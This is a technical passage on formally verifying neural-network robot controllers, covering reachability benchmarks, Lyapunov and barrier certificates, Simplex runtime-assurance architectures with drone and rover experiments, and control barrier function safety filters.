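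| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Undecided | Undecided |

The two columns of results are not directly comparable because CLIPPER works in discrete time. It computes the state only at the end of each step and approximates the motion in between. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a cart at 2 metres per second moves 20 centimetres between checks, so a discrete-time proof could miss a brief collision. On the discrete versions, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold. CORA proved the continuous quadrotor but left the discrete one undecided. Akinwande and colleagues warn that a result for one version does not necessarily hold for the other, because the discrete loop behaves differently.

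The docking problem is hard to verify even though it has few state variables. Its controller has about 68,000 parameters, compared with about 9,300 for the quadrotor's, and the proof must cover 40 seconds. Simulated flights look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time".

The navigation results are more encouraging. CORA verified one controller about 180 times as fast as another with the same task and size. The faster one to verify was trained on small sets of states instead of single points, which makes its output less sensitive to small changes in its input. Engineers can therefore train a controller in a way that makes it easier to verify.

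The starting ranges in these problems are narrow. The quadrotor begins within 40 centimetres of a fixed point in each direction, moving at up to 0.4 metres per second along each axis. It starts perfectly level and isn't rotating, and there is no wind, so a proof for these conditions doesn't cover a drone that a gust has tipped sideways. CORA proved that the quadrotor climbs to within 6 centimetres of a height of 1 metre and is in that range at the end of the 5 seconds.

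### Certificates with no time limit

Five seconds of guaranteed safety is much weaker than a safe set, which has no time limit. Engineers can remove the time limit with a certificate, a function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities under the closed loop. A tool then has to check only one step from every state in a region, instead of many steps from a small starting set.

A Lyapunov function V shows that the plant settles at a target state, such as hovering at a fixed point. If x⁺ is the state one step after x, a verifier must prove three conditions for every x with V(x) ≤ c:

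- V(x) = 0 at the target
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else
- V(x⁺) < V(x) everywhere except at the target.

Because V can only fall, the plant cannot leave the region V(x) ≤ c. V(x) = x² works for the example plant above, x⁺ = 0.9x, because V(x⁺) = 0.81x² ≤ x². This one comparison replaces the 20 steps of interval arithmetic. If the region V(x) ≤ c lies inside the constraint set, the proof also establishes safety.

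Safety alone does not require the plant to settle anywhere, so a barrier certificate h can make do with weaker conditions:

- if h(x) ≥ 0, then x is in the constraint set
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x⁺) ≥ 0 for every permitted disturbance.

The cart's margin under full braking, d − v²/(2a), is a barrier certificate that engineers can write by hand. (Barrier functions can also correct commands while a robot runs, but here they serve only as a proof made beforehand.)

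For a more complicated plant, there may be no obvious formula for V or h, so engineers use a second neural network and train it together with the controller. The training penalises both networks wherever a sampled state breaks one of the inequalities. A verifier then searches the whole region for violations, and the engineers add any it finds to the training data. They repeat this cycle until the verifier proves the inequalities, and only that final check counts as a proof.

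The VNN-COMP benchmark of safety certificates combines the controller, the plant's motion and the certificate into one network, so ordinary verification tools can check the barrier conditions over the whole bounded state space. Three tools answered all 12 questions, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. The even split may be because the benchmark includes certificates from before and after a final round of fine-tuning.

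The stability benchmark tests whether V decreases within certain regions around the target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties, and no other tool proved any. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of α,β-CROWN report that a new method more than halved the running time for such problems. However, the plant in this benchmark is itself a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. These proofs apply to a real quadrotor only if engineers also bound the error of that imitation.

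These certificates cover at most six state variables, half as many as the quadrotor proof in the previous table. They have to hold throughout a region, and the work of checking it grows steeply with each variable. Dividing every range into ten parts gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve. Branch and bound avoids much of this work by splitting only where the bounds are loose, but the work still grows with each variable.

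### Proofs for model predictive control

An optimisation-based controller needs a different kind of proof, because a solver computes its commands at each step. For model predictive control, engineers usually start by proving recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimisation problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

The proof relies on every plan ending at rest, or in another state from which a known controller can continue safely. Suppose the current plan, u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁, satisfies every constraint. The controller applies u₀. At the next step, the commands u₁, …, u_N₋₁, followed by one command from the known controller, form another plan that satisfies every constraint. A solution therefore exists at that step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

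This argument depends on the plant moving exactly as predicted. To allow for errors, engineers can add a feedback rule that steers the plant back towards the plan, and tighten the constraints. Suppose each step adds up to 1 centimetre of position error and the feedback removes a tenth of the existing error. The total error cannot exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 centimetres. If the planner treats the wall as 10 centimetres closer and keeps enough braking in reserve for the feedback, the proof holds again, although the cart stops a little early.

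Recursive feasibility shows that a solution exists, but the solver still has to find it in time. For some convex problems, engineers can prove a limit on the number of iterations. One example is a quadratic objective whose only constraints are upper and lower limits on each command. A simple solver repeatedly moves the commands a short way downhill and resets any that are outside their limits to the nearest permitted value. With a suitable step length, each iteration multiplies the distance from the best solution by at most 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the ratio between the objective's strongest and weakest curvature. If κ is 10 and the starting distance is at most 1, the distance is below 0.001 after 66 iterations, whatever state the plant is in. At 10 microseconds per iteration, this takes at most 0.66 milliseconds. The safety proof then has to allow for the remaining error of up to 0.001.

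Limits on the state, such as the distance to a wall, make the resetting step harder. Solvers exist for these problems too, but the provable bounds on their iterations are often far above the number they need in practice. For non-convex problems, there is generally no useful bound. Stopping after a single iteration, as Lee's humanoid controller does, limits the computing time but does not guarantee a plan that satisfies every constraint.

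Engineers can avoid running a solver on the robot by training a network to imitate the optimised controller. The network for the unicycle-like car, for example, imitates a model predictive controller. Because the imitation is not exact, the network needs its own proof, even if the original controller has one. CORA produced the proof for the car's network in eight seconds.

### Comparison with controllers on real robots

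Some controllers on real robots are no larger than the networks that tools have verified. The Delft racing drone's network has the same three layers of 64 neurons as the quadrotor benchmark, and RAPTOR's is smaller. So network size is not the obstacle to a proof for these drones.

The main difficulty is the task. The benchmark quadrotor receives 10 commands a second, so a 5-second proof covers 50 steps. The Delft drone receives 500 a second, so the same proof would cover 2,500 steps, and a 17-second race would take about 8,500. The drone also flies close to its physical limits, where small errors in the enclosure matter most. For RAPTOR, each number in the network's memory adds a state variable to the proof.

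Vision-language-action models are also too large for the tools to verify. Typical ones are more than 20 times as large as VGGNet-16, which the tools checked on single images but not on motion. They are at least 44,000 times as large as the docking controller, which CORA could not verify.

### Camera images and missing specifications

A safety rule such as "stay 1 metre from people" is easy to write in terms of positions. But a camera-based controller receives pixels, and no formula describes every image that a camera might record near a person. Engineers can use a simpler description instead, but the proof then covers only that description.

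The VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly. The best tools solved 99 of 100 cases, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the scene. This reduced the input to four numbers, and nine tools solved all 60 cases. These results hold for generated images, so somebody still has to show that real images are similar enough.

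In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the estimated state differs from the true one by no more than a fixed amount, which lets them leave the images out of the proof. A verification tool bounds the commands that the network could output for any estimate in that range. The method then works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the worst combination of errors and disturbances could cause a failure. It avoids much of the error that builds up when a tool encloses the reachable set in simple shapes. However, such calculations usually use a grid over all the state variables, so the computation they need also rises steeply with each added variable.

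The result depends on the assumed bound on the error. Lin and colleagues note that engineers can always choose a bound large enough to cover every error that occurs, though a larger bound makes the result more cautious. In practice, they have to know how large the errors can get. A bound based on the Delft drone's normal flights, for example, would probably not have covered the errors that led to its two crashes.

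Even with perfect sensors, engineers may leave out a requirement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project in which engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robotic arm for capturing space debris, covering matters such as collisions, the point of contact and the force applied. Tests on a physical arm showed that the hardware could not fully meet some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

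The first version of the competition's standard language also could not express requirements that involve several networks, or several uses of the same one. The 2026 version supports these, so an engineer could use it to specify, for example, that a retrained network's output must never differ from the old one's by more than a set amount.

### Rounding errors, retraining and the value of a proof

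Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas a robot's processor rounds its results. Two processors may even get slightly different outputs from the same network because they add numbers in a different order. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition rules for this reason. A tool keeps its points for a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the organisers no longer treat that counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, provided they know that rounding errors are smaller than the gap between the two limits. Some tools, including PyRAT, can account for rounding in their own calculations.

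Retraining is a bigger practical problem. Any change to the weights invalidates the proof, and the new network may be much harder to verify even if it performs just as well. When researchers checked 60,000 properties of image classifiers they had trained specifically for verification, 2,994 checks reached the 1,000-second limit without producing an answer, using almost 35 days of computing time in total. A team that updates its controller every week cannot plan around a proof that may not finish. A controller that keeps learning while it operates would need a new proof after every update.

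The advantage of a successful proof is that the controller can run without intervention. A monitor has to act before the last safe moment, so it sometimes overrides a command that would have been safe, and a Simplex architecture also needs a proved backup controller. A proved controller needs no monitor or backup and keeps its full performance. A direct proof is therefore attractive for small, stable controllers with well-measured states. The cruise controller comes close, since CORA proved it safe in about three seconds of computing. But that proof covers only five seconds of driving in which the car in front brakes in one particular way. Engineers would have to extend it to every other situation on the road before they could leave out the monitor.

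## Switching to a verified backup controller

The Simplex architecture lets an unverified controller control the robot as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep it safe. Engineers have to verify both the backup controller and the monitor that switches to it. Deciding when to switch is difficult because the monitor must act while the backup can still prevent an accident, but switching too early loses the performance that made the unverified controller worth having.

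### Origins and parts

Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the plant. If the new version misbehaved, a trusted one took over. Sha broadened the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's thesis (2008), supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

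In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, remove or change any. A verified check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the result fails the check, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

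Robots need a different check, because nobody can tell from a single motor command whether it is correct. It is enough to know that the backup could still rescue the plant afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might leave the backup unable to do so and to allow all others, including bad ones.

The architecture has three parts. The unverified controller drives the robot in normal operation, the verified backup can take over from it, and the monitor reads the robot's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. Zheng and colleagues stress that the backup need not have the same functions as the unverified controller. For example, a delivery robot's backup might only stop the robot.

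Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller developed for that aircraft and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. Engineers trusted the 747 laws because they were well understood and had been in use for more than 25 years. That is weaker evidence than the proof that later designs require for a backup.

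### Switching at the edge of an ellipsoid

The monitor needs a description of the backup's safe set that it can check quickly. The older method uses a Lyapunov function. If the plant and the backup are both linear, the closed loop has the form ẋ = Ax. The engineer looks for a symmetric matrix P that makes V(x) = xᵀPx positive everywhere except at the target and makes AᵀP + PA negative definite, so that V always falls. The states with V(x) ≤ c then form an ellipsoid around the target that the plant cannot leave under the backup. The engineer makes c as large as possible while keeping the ellipsoid inside the constraint set and the backup's commands within the motors' limits. These conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which are convex, so a standard solver can search for the ellipsoid with the largest volume.

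Suppose a cart has to hold its position midway between two walls, each 1 metre away. Let p be its distance from the middle and v its speed, both positive to the right. The backup commands an acceleration of u = −p − v. With V = p² + v², the rate of change of V is

2pv + 2v(−p − v) = −2v²,

which is never positive, so V cannot grow. The states with V ≤ 1 form a disc that just touches both walls. Inside it, the backup never commands more than about 1.41 metres per second squared, which is within the cart's limit of 2. The monitor only has to square two numbers, add them and switch before the sum exceeds 1.

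This check takes little computation but is very cautious. If the cart is 0.9 metres left of the middle and moving right at 1 metre per second, it has 1.9 metres of free track ahead and could stop within 0.25 metres. But V is 1.81, so the monitor rejects this state. The disc covers only 42% of the states from which full braking would keep the cart off the walls. A backup with different gains would give a larger ellipse, but the true safe set has corners that no ellipse can fill.

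*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) recovers some of the lost states by calculating ahead while the plant runs. When the state is outside the ellipsoid, the monitor computes where the backup would take the plant. It accepts the state if that motion satisfies every constraint and ends inside the ellipsoid. The cart in the example would pass, because the backup brings it into the disc in less than half a second. On an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, the method more than doubled the region in which engineers could verify that the backup would recover the plant. However, the reachability calculation has to finish on time at every check.

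The simple ellipsoid rule must also account for the time between checks, since the plant's state could be inside the ellipsoid at one check and outside at the next. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three remedies. Engineers can shrink the region by the furthest the state can move in one step. If the plant is deterministic, the monitor can simulate the next step. Otherwise, it can compute every state the plant could reach in one step and check that all of them are inside.

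### Looking two check periods ahead

SOTER, the robot programming framework by Desai and colleagues, also computes reachable states, but over two check periods and for every command the motors could receive. Let S be the backup's safe set, and let R be a smaller set inside it, from which the monitor may return control. Reach(s, *, t) is the set of all states the plant could reach from state s within time t, where the star stands for a controller that may do anything. The monitor applies these rules once every Δ:

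- If the unverified controller is in charge and Reach(s, *, 2Δ) is not entirely inside S, switch to the backup.
- If the backup is in charge and s is in R, return control to the unverified controller.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The look-ahead covers two periods because one can pass before the next check and another before the backup issues its first command.

Consider the cart driving at a wall again, with both its braking and its acceleration limited to a = 2 metres per second squared. The worst command is full acceleration towards the wall. In a time h, the cart would cover vh + ½ah² and reach a speed of v + ah, from which it needs (v + ah)²/(2a) to stop. Adding the two distances gives the smallest gap the monitor can accept:

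d = v²/(2a) + 2vh + ah².

At v = 2 metres per second with Δ = 0.1 seconds, h is 0.2 seconds and the monitor must switch at a gap of 1 + 0.8 + 0.08 = 1.88 metres. With Δ = 0.05 seconds, the required gap falls to 1.42 metres. A monitor that checked continuously and switched instantly could wait until the gap was 1 metre. Slow checking therefore accounts for much of the performance that Simplex gives up.

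The worst case uses all of the extra distance. Suppose the gap is exactly 1.88 metres at one check, so the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge, and the controller immediately accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, 0.1 seconds later, the gap is 1.67 metres, the speed is 2.2 metres per second and the monitor switches to the backup. The backup may take another 0.1 seconds to start. By then the gap is 1.44 metres and the speed is 2.4 metres per second, and full braking stops the cart in exactly 1.44 metres. A monitor that looked only one period ahead would have left the unverified controller in charge until the gap was 1.42 metres, and the same sequence of events would then have sent the cart into the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

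Most controllers do not accelerate toward walls, so the rule often intervenes unnecessarily. Desai and colleagues accept this so that they can treat the unverified controller as a black box. The proof needs only the range of commands the controller can output. They point out that engineers could restrict the analysis to the commands a particular controller actually gives, but would then have to reason about that controller's behaviour.

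Phan and colleagues compromise by testing only the command that the controller has just proposed, for one step. With 0.1-second steps, the monitor would accept a command to cruise at 2 metres per second if the gap is at least 1.2 metres, and a command to accelerate fully if it is at least 1.42 metres. This works only if the monitor receives each command before the motors do and can replace it within the same step.

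*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) automatically derives simple conditions for switching in both directions from a barrier certificate for the backup controller, which avoids computing reachable sets during operation. In simulations of a microgrid, a small local electricity network, the monitor switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. However, engineers must first find a barrier certificate, and a conservative certificate makes the switching conditions conservative too.

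### Why the plant stays safe

A SOTER programmer declares a module by naming the unverified controller, the backup and Δ, and by supplying two functions that test whether to switch in each direction. The compiler then generates the monitor. In one example from the drone, the unverified controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the backup every 60 and the monitor every 150. The safety theorem applies if the module is well-formed, which means that it meets five conditions:

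- The monitor runs every Δ, and each controller runs at least that often.
- Both controllers publish their commands to the same topics.
- From any state in S, the backup keeps the plant in S forever.
- From any state in S, the backup brings the plant into R within a finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From any state in R, no sequence of commands can take the plant out of S within 2Δ.

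Because of the third condition, S has to be smaller than the constraint set. For the cart, it has to be the set where d ≥ v²/(2a).

Desai and colleagues prove that at all times either the backup is in charge and the state is in S, or the unverified controller is in charge and no command can take the plant out of S within the next Δ. They prove the theorem by induction from one check to the next.

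The monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge only if the plant cannot leave S within 2Δ, so at least Δ of that time remains at every moment until the next check. If the monitor switches to the backup, the previous check still guarantees that the plant will be in S for another Δ. The backup runs at least once in that time and, by its own proof, keeps the plant in S for as long as it stays in charge. The monitor returns control only when the state is in R, where the unverified controller cannot take the plant out of S within 2Δ. Every module starts with the backup in charge, so the statement is true at the beginning if the plant starts in S.

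This argument holds however the unverified controller works, provided the state estimates are accurate and someone has proved the conditions on S and R. SOTER leaves those proofs to other tools. For the drone, the team used FaSTrack to generate the backup controller and the Level Set Toolbox to compute the states from which the drone could hit an obstacle within 2Δ.

### Returning control

In the original Simplex design, a controller that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This makes sense for a faulty software upgrade, but a learned controller may handle one corner badly and drive well everywhere else.

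Automatic return can leave the cart stuck if its backup can only brake. Suppose the backup stops the cart 5 centimetres from the wall. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, even a stationary cart needs a gap of 8 centimetres to be in R, because in 0.2 seconds of full acceleration it would cover 4 centimetres and then need another 4 to stop. The cart is safe but outside R, so it never moves again. The fourth condition, which the safety proof does not use, prevents this by requiring a backup that can reverse.

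Returning control too early causes the opposite problem, repeated switching. Suppose the backup starts to brake at a gap of 1.88 metres. Braking keeps the margin d − v²/(2a) constant, but the margin the monitor requires shrinks as the cart slows, so the cart is back in R almost immediately. If the controller that regains control then accelerates, the monitor has to switch again. A smaller R or a shorter Δ changes the balance between the two problems, but Desai and colleagues leave both choices to the programmer.

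Phan and colleagues set the two thresholds further apart. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and needs 20 centimetres to brake from that speed. At top speed, the monitor switches to the backup if the next command would bring an obstacle closer than 41 centimetres. The backup stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading and drives on slowly enough to stay safe. The monitor returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, which guarantees several steps without another switch. For other plants, the team simulates the unverified controller a short time ahead and returns control only if it would not trigger the monitor in that time.

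A fixed waiting time is simpler but can reduce performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The backup controller steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path, at no more than half a metre per second. In simulations it needed up to 12.45 seconds to settle on the path, so the monitor keeps it active for at least that long. The table gives results from 30 simulated runs per controller on a track with sharp corners.

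| Controller | Average speed | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Learned controller with Simplex | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Under-trained controller alone | 0.805 m/s | 2.753 m |
| Under-trained controller with Simplex | 0.500 m/s | 0.936 m |
| Backup alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Conventional ROS controller | 0.949 m/s | 0.734 m |

On this track, Simplex kept both learned controllers within the 1-metre limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the backup alone. The conventional controller was nearly twice as fast and also stayed within the limit, though no monitor enforced it. On a gently curving track, the monitor barely intervened, and the learned controller kept its full speed of about 0.54 metres per second.

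The table also shows a gap in the safety argument. The team had estimated the backup's safe region from 1.19 million simulations. When the simulated robot started inside that region, it never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. With the under-trained controller, the robot strayed 0.936 metres. The simulated paths had no corners as sharp as those on the track.

### Combining several modules

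SOTER gives each risky component of a robot its own module. The surveillance drone has one for the motion planner, one for the low-level flight controller and one for the battery. A single monitor for the whole robot would need a single backup for everything the robot does.

The same scheme can protect the battery as well as control motion. The battery module's unverified part passes the planner's route on to the flight controller, and its backup is a planner that lands the drone. The monitor must start the landing when the charge falls below the sum of the most a landing could use and the most any command could use within 2Δ. If these are 15% and 1% of the battery, the threshold is 16%. The monitor returns control to the unverified part only when the battery is more than 85% full. Battery charge changes slowly compared with the drone's position, so this module can use a much longer Δ.

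Desai and colleagues show that the guarantees of all the modules hold together if no two modules share a node or publish to the same topic. Each module's proof allows for arbitrary behaviour by the rest of the system, so adding a proved module only narrows what can happen. Engineers can therefore prove the modules one at a time.

That independence is also a restriction, because SOTER has no mechanism for coordinating switches between components. If the flight controller's backup can follow only slow, gentle paths, for example, the planner needs to switch to such paths when the backup takes over. Component-based Simplex, which Phan and other colleagues proposed in 2017, coordinates switches through contracts. Each component's contract lists what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees to them. If a switch in one component changes its guarantee, the components that relied on the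 old guarantee switch too. The team used this method to prove that a simulated ground rover never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle. The method requires more design work, since engineers have to write contracts that fit together in every permitted combination of modes. A fault in one component can also make several others switch to their slower backups.

### SOTER's drone experiments

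Desai and colleagues first measured how much the monitor slowed the drone on the four-waypoint course where PX4 had overshot into obstacles. The drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly from the first waypoint to the fourth with PX4 alone and 24 seconds with the backup alone. With the monitor switching between them, it took 14 seconds, which was 40% longer than with PX4 alone but 10 seconds less than with the backup alone.

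In a longer test, a simulated drone running the full set of modules flew between random waypoints for 104 hours, covering about 1,505 kilometres. The unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. On 109 occasions, a backup took over and avoided a potential failure. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

In all 34 cases, the monitor had switched, but the computer did not run the backup in time. These crashes do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the backup runs at least once every Δ. About a quarter of the emergencies ended in a crash, even though the simulation had stationary obstacles, a known map and no wind. The software relied on an ordinary operating system's timers. Desai and colleagues expect that an operating system with real-time scheduling would prevent such crashes, but they had not tried one.

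Sha listed timeliness among the properties that engineers must verify in any Simplex system. They must also show that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the backup or the monitor, and that the backup works correctly under all assumed faults.

The drone might have survived without help in some of the 109 successful interventions, because the monitor switches whenever some sequence of commands could lead to disaster. Repeating the flights over the same routes with the monitor disabled would show how many crashes it prevented.

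### Retraining the unverified controller

In a standard Simplex system, a high-performance controller that makes a mistake will repeat it when the same situation recurs. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to correct such mistakes by retraining the controller, a neural network, during operation. While the backup controller is in charge, the network keeps proposing commands, but they do not reach the motors. A simulation predicts the effect of each command over one time step, and the training algorithm penalises the network if the command would have taken the plant out of the safe set.

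The team tried this on the simulated rover, which had to reach a target through a field of 12 round obstacles. The monitor switched to the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave time for about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without the backup.

| Network | Unrecoverable command | Reached target | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 runs | 865 runs | 35 runs |
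| After 20,000 updates | 79 runs | 872 runs | 49 runs |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 runs | 907 runs | 50 runs |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 runs | 970 runs | 22 runs |

These 71,000 updates improved the network more than another 3 million steps of ordinary training did. The updates were concentrated on the places where the rover got into trouble. However, the obstacles did not move, so the results show only that the network got better at one familiar course.

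A learned controller can become dependent on its monitor if it is not trained to avoid the commands the monitor replaces. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, some controllers learned with a monitor that replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and used only the safe command as a training example. When later tested without the monitor, these controllers output an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Controllers penalised for unrecoverable commands during training never did so in their tests.

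Neural Simplex needs a model of the plant and enough computing power to train a network on board. Each update to the network also makes earlier test results less relevant, but it does not weaken the safety proof, which does not depend on the network's weights. The monitor is still needed after retraining, because even the best retrained rover controller gave an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs.

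### Checking the backup as it runs

Verifying a backup controller beforehand limits engineers to fairly simple controllers. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes this requirement with a design called Black-Box Simplex, which allows the backup to be a model predictive controller or even another neural network. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by computers.)

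At each step, the unverified controller proposes one command. The backup proposes a sequence of commands to follow it, which should bring the plant to a state where it can safely remain, such as at rest. The monitor computes the whole resulting motion. If the motion breaks no constraint, the monitor applies the unverified controller's command and stores the backup's sequence. If the motion breaks a constraint, or the backup doesn't produce a sequence in time, the monitor applies the next command from the sequence stored earlier.

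Suppose the cart is 1.3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, with control steps of 0.1 seconds. The unverified controller proposes to cruise for one step, and the backup proposes ten steps of full braking after that. The cart would cover 0.2 metres cruising and 1 metre braking, so the monitor accepts. One step later, the gap is 1.1 metres and the controller again proposes to cruise. Cruising for another step and then braking would take 1.2 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and follows the stored braking sequence. The cart stops 10 centimetres from the wall, even if the backup program has crashed.

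If the plant starts with a safe stored sequence, it always has one, because the monitor replaces a sequence only with another that it has checked. Recursive feasibility in model predictive control follows from the same argument, except that it relies on the solver instead of the monitor. A poor backup makes the robot slower but not less safe, because when the backup fails to find an escape that exists, the monitor rejects a harmless command. The simulated test cases include groups of robots with model predictive controllers as backups and groups of F-16 aircraft with neural networks as backups.

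Each check takes more computation because the monitor has to predict the cart's motion over 11 steps instead of comparing two numbers. If the model allows for disturbances, the monitor also has to bound every motion they could cause. In their 2026 review of Simplex designs, Jäger and colleagues warn that such checks may not finish on time on a robot's small processor. The stored sequence keeps the plant safe when a check is late, but if checks are often late, the unverified controller will rarely be in control.

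### Choosing among several backups

Using more than one backup also reduces unnecessary switching. A cautious controller can recover the robot from more states, while a faster one recovers it sooner. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 design had a single backup and a long waiting time. They later built a version that chooses between two backups.

The monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to and allows the command if at least one backup could recover the robot from there. Otherwise, it switches to the last backup that passed this test, and it may change to a faster one as the robot gets closer to the path. Each change must shorten the recovery, so the monitor cannot alternate endlessly between backups. It returns control to the unverified controller once the robot enters an ellipsoid in which the active backup is certain to stabilise it, rather than after a fixed time. Reachability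 analysis replaced a sample of simulations for computing the backups' safe regions, and took about 100 minutes for each candidate.

In an idealised simulation, the researchers reversed the robot's steering commands for three seconds to force an emergency. When the monitor switched to a backup, the robot was on average 0.406 metres from the path with only the cautious backup available, 0.392 metres with only the faster one, and 0.439 metres with both. Adding the second backup therefore let the unverified controller get only slightly farther from the path before the switch. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in all 1,000 runs of each version.

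The same rule failed on the real robot. The simulations used a look-ahead of one step, or 0.05 seconds, but the real robot's wheels slip and its motors take time to respond. The team repeated the test on circular paths with longer look-aheads. The table shows the combined results for three curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Cautious backup | Faster backup | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10 violations, 16 interventions | 9 violations, 20 interventions | 8 violations, 12 interventions |
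| 0.25 s | 13 violations, 24 interventions | 14 violations, 18 interventions | 9 violations, 16 interventions |
| 0.5 s | 0 violations, 41 interventions | 0 violations, 45 interventions | 3 violations, 43 interventions |
| 0.75 s | 0 violations, 25 interventions | 0 violations, 21 interventions | 0 violations, 24 interventions |

With the shortest look-ahead, the robot strayed more than 11 metres in the worst case. With a half-second look-ahead, each backup was safe by itself, but the combination broke the limit three times, all when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Adding the second backup had made the system less conservative, and some of that conservatism was needed because the model was slightly wrong.

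The researchers then set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds for three runs on an urban test track, with a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver. The monitor intervened about once per run, for at most about a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. Because they chose the look-ahead from experiments, the real robot's safety depends on those experiments as well as on the reachability proof. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that a proof can determine the look-ahead instead.

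A longer look-ahead can allow for a small, steady error in the model, but a broken actuator may change the robot's dynamics so much that the backup's proof no longer applies. For this case, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha propose RSimplex, which adds a monitor for the difference between expected and actual motion and uses a backup designed to tolerate physical faults. This makes the backup more complex, and its proof has to cover the damaged robot as well as the intact one.

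## Correcting commands with a safety filter

A Simplex monitor can only accept the unverified controller's command or hand control to the backup. If the cart's controller proposes slightly too much speed, the result is full braking. A safety filter can choose any command the motors accept. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the current state x and the desired command u_des and returns the command the motors receive. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

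minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all permitted commands u, such that u keeps the plant in the safe set.

If u_des is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Deciding whether a command is safe is hard because the command acts only for a moment, while the plant has to stay in the safe set forever. A control barrier function turns this requirement into an inequality that the filter can check immediately.

### The limit on the cart's acceleration

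Let u be the cart's acceleration towards the wall, so that braking is negative. The distance d falls at rate v, and v changes at rate u. The margin h = d − v²/(2a) therefore changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a).

A filter could require ḣ ≥ 0, so that the margin never shrinks. But a moving cart can meet that requirement only by braking fully, even when the wall is a kilometre away. The filter instead lets the margin shrink at a rate proportional to its size:

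ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number the engineer chooses. The margin is then never less than h(0)e^(−αt), so a cart that starts with a positive margin keeps one. Substituting ḣ and dividing by v gives a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At d = 2 metres, v = 2 metres per second and a = 2 metres per second squared, h is 1 metre. With α = 1, the limit is −1, so the cart must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder. With α = 2, the limit is 0 and the cart may hold its speed. The filter outputs the smaller of u_des and the limit.

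The cart can always satisfy this condition. When it is moving and h is at least 0, αh/v is also at least 0, so the limit is never below −a and full braking is always allowed. At h = 0, full braking is the only command allowed. When the cart is stationary, ḣ is zero for every command, so the condition holds. A control barrier function is a function h for which some permitted command satisfies the inequality at every state in the set, whereas a barrier certificate describes the plant under one fixed controller.

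With h = d, the rate of change of h would be −v, which does not contain u, so the filter could not correct the acceleration.

α determines how early the filter intervenes. The cart may cruise while αh ≥ v. At 2 metres per second, it must start braking at 3 metres from the wall with α = 1, at 2 metres with α = 2 and at 1.4 metres with α = 5. As α grows, this distance approaches 1 metre, the shortest distance in which full braking can stop the cart.

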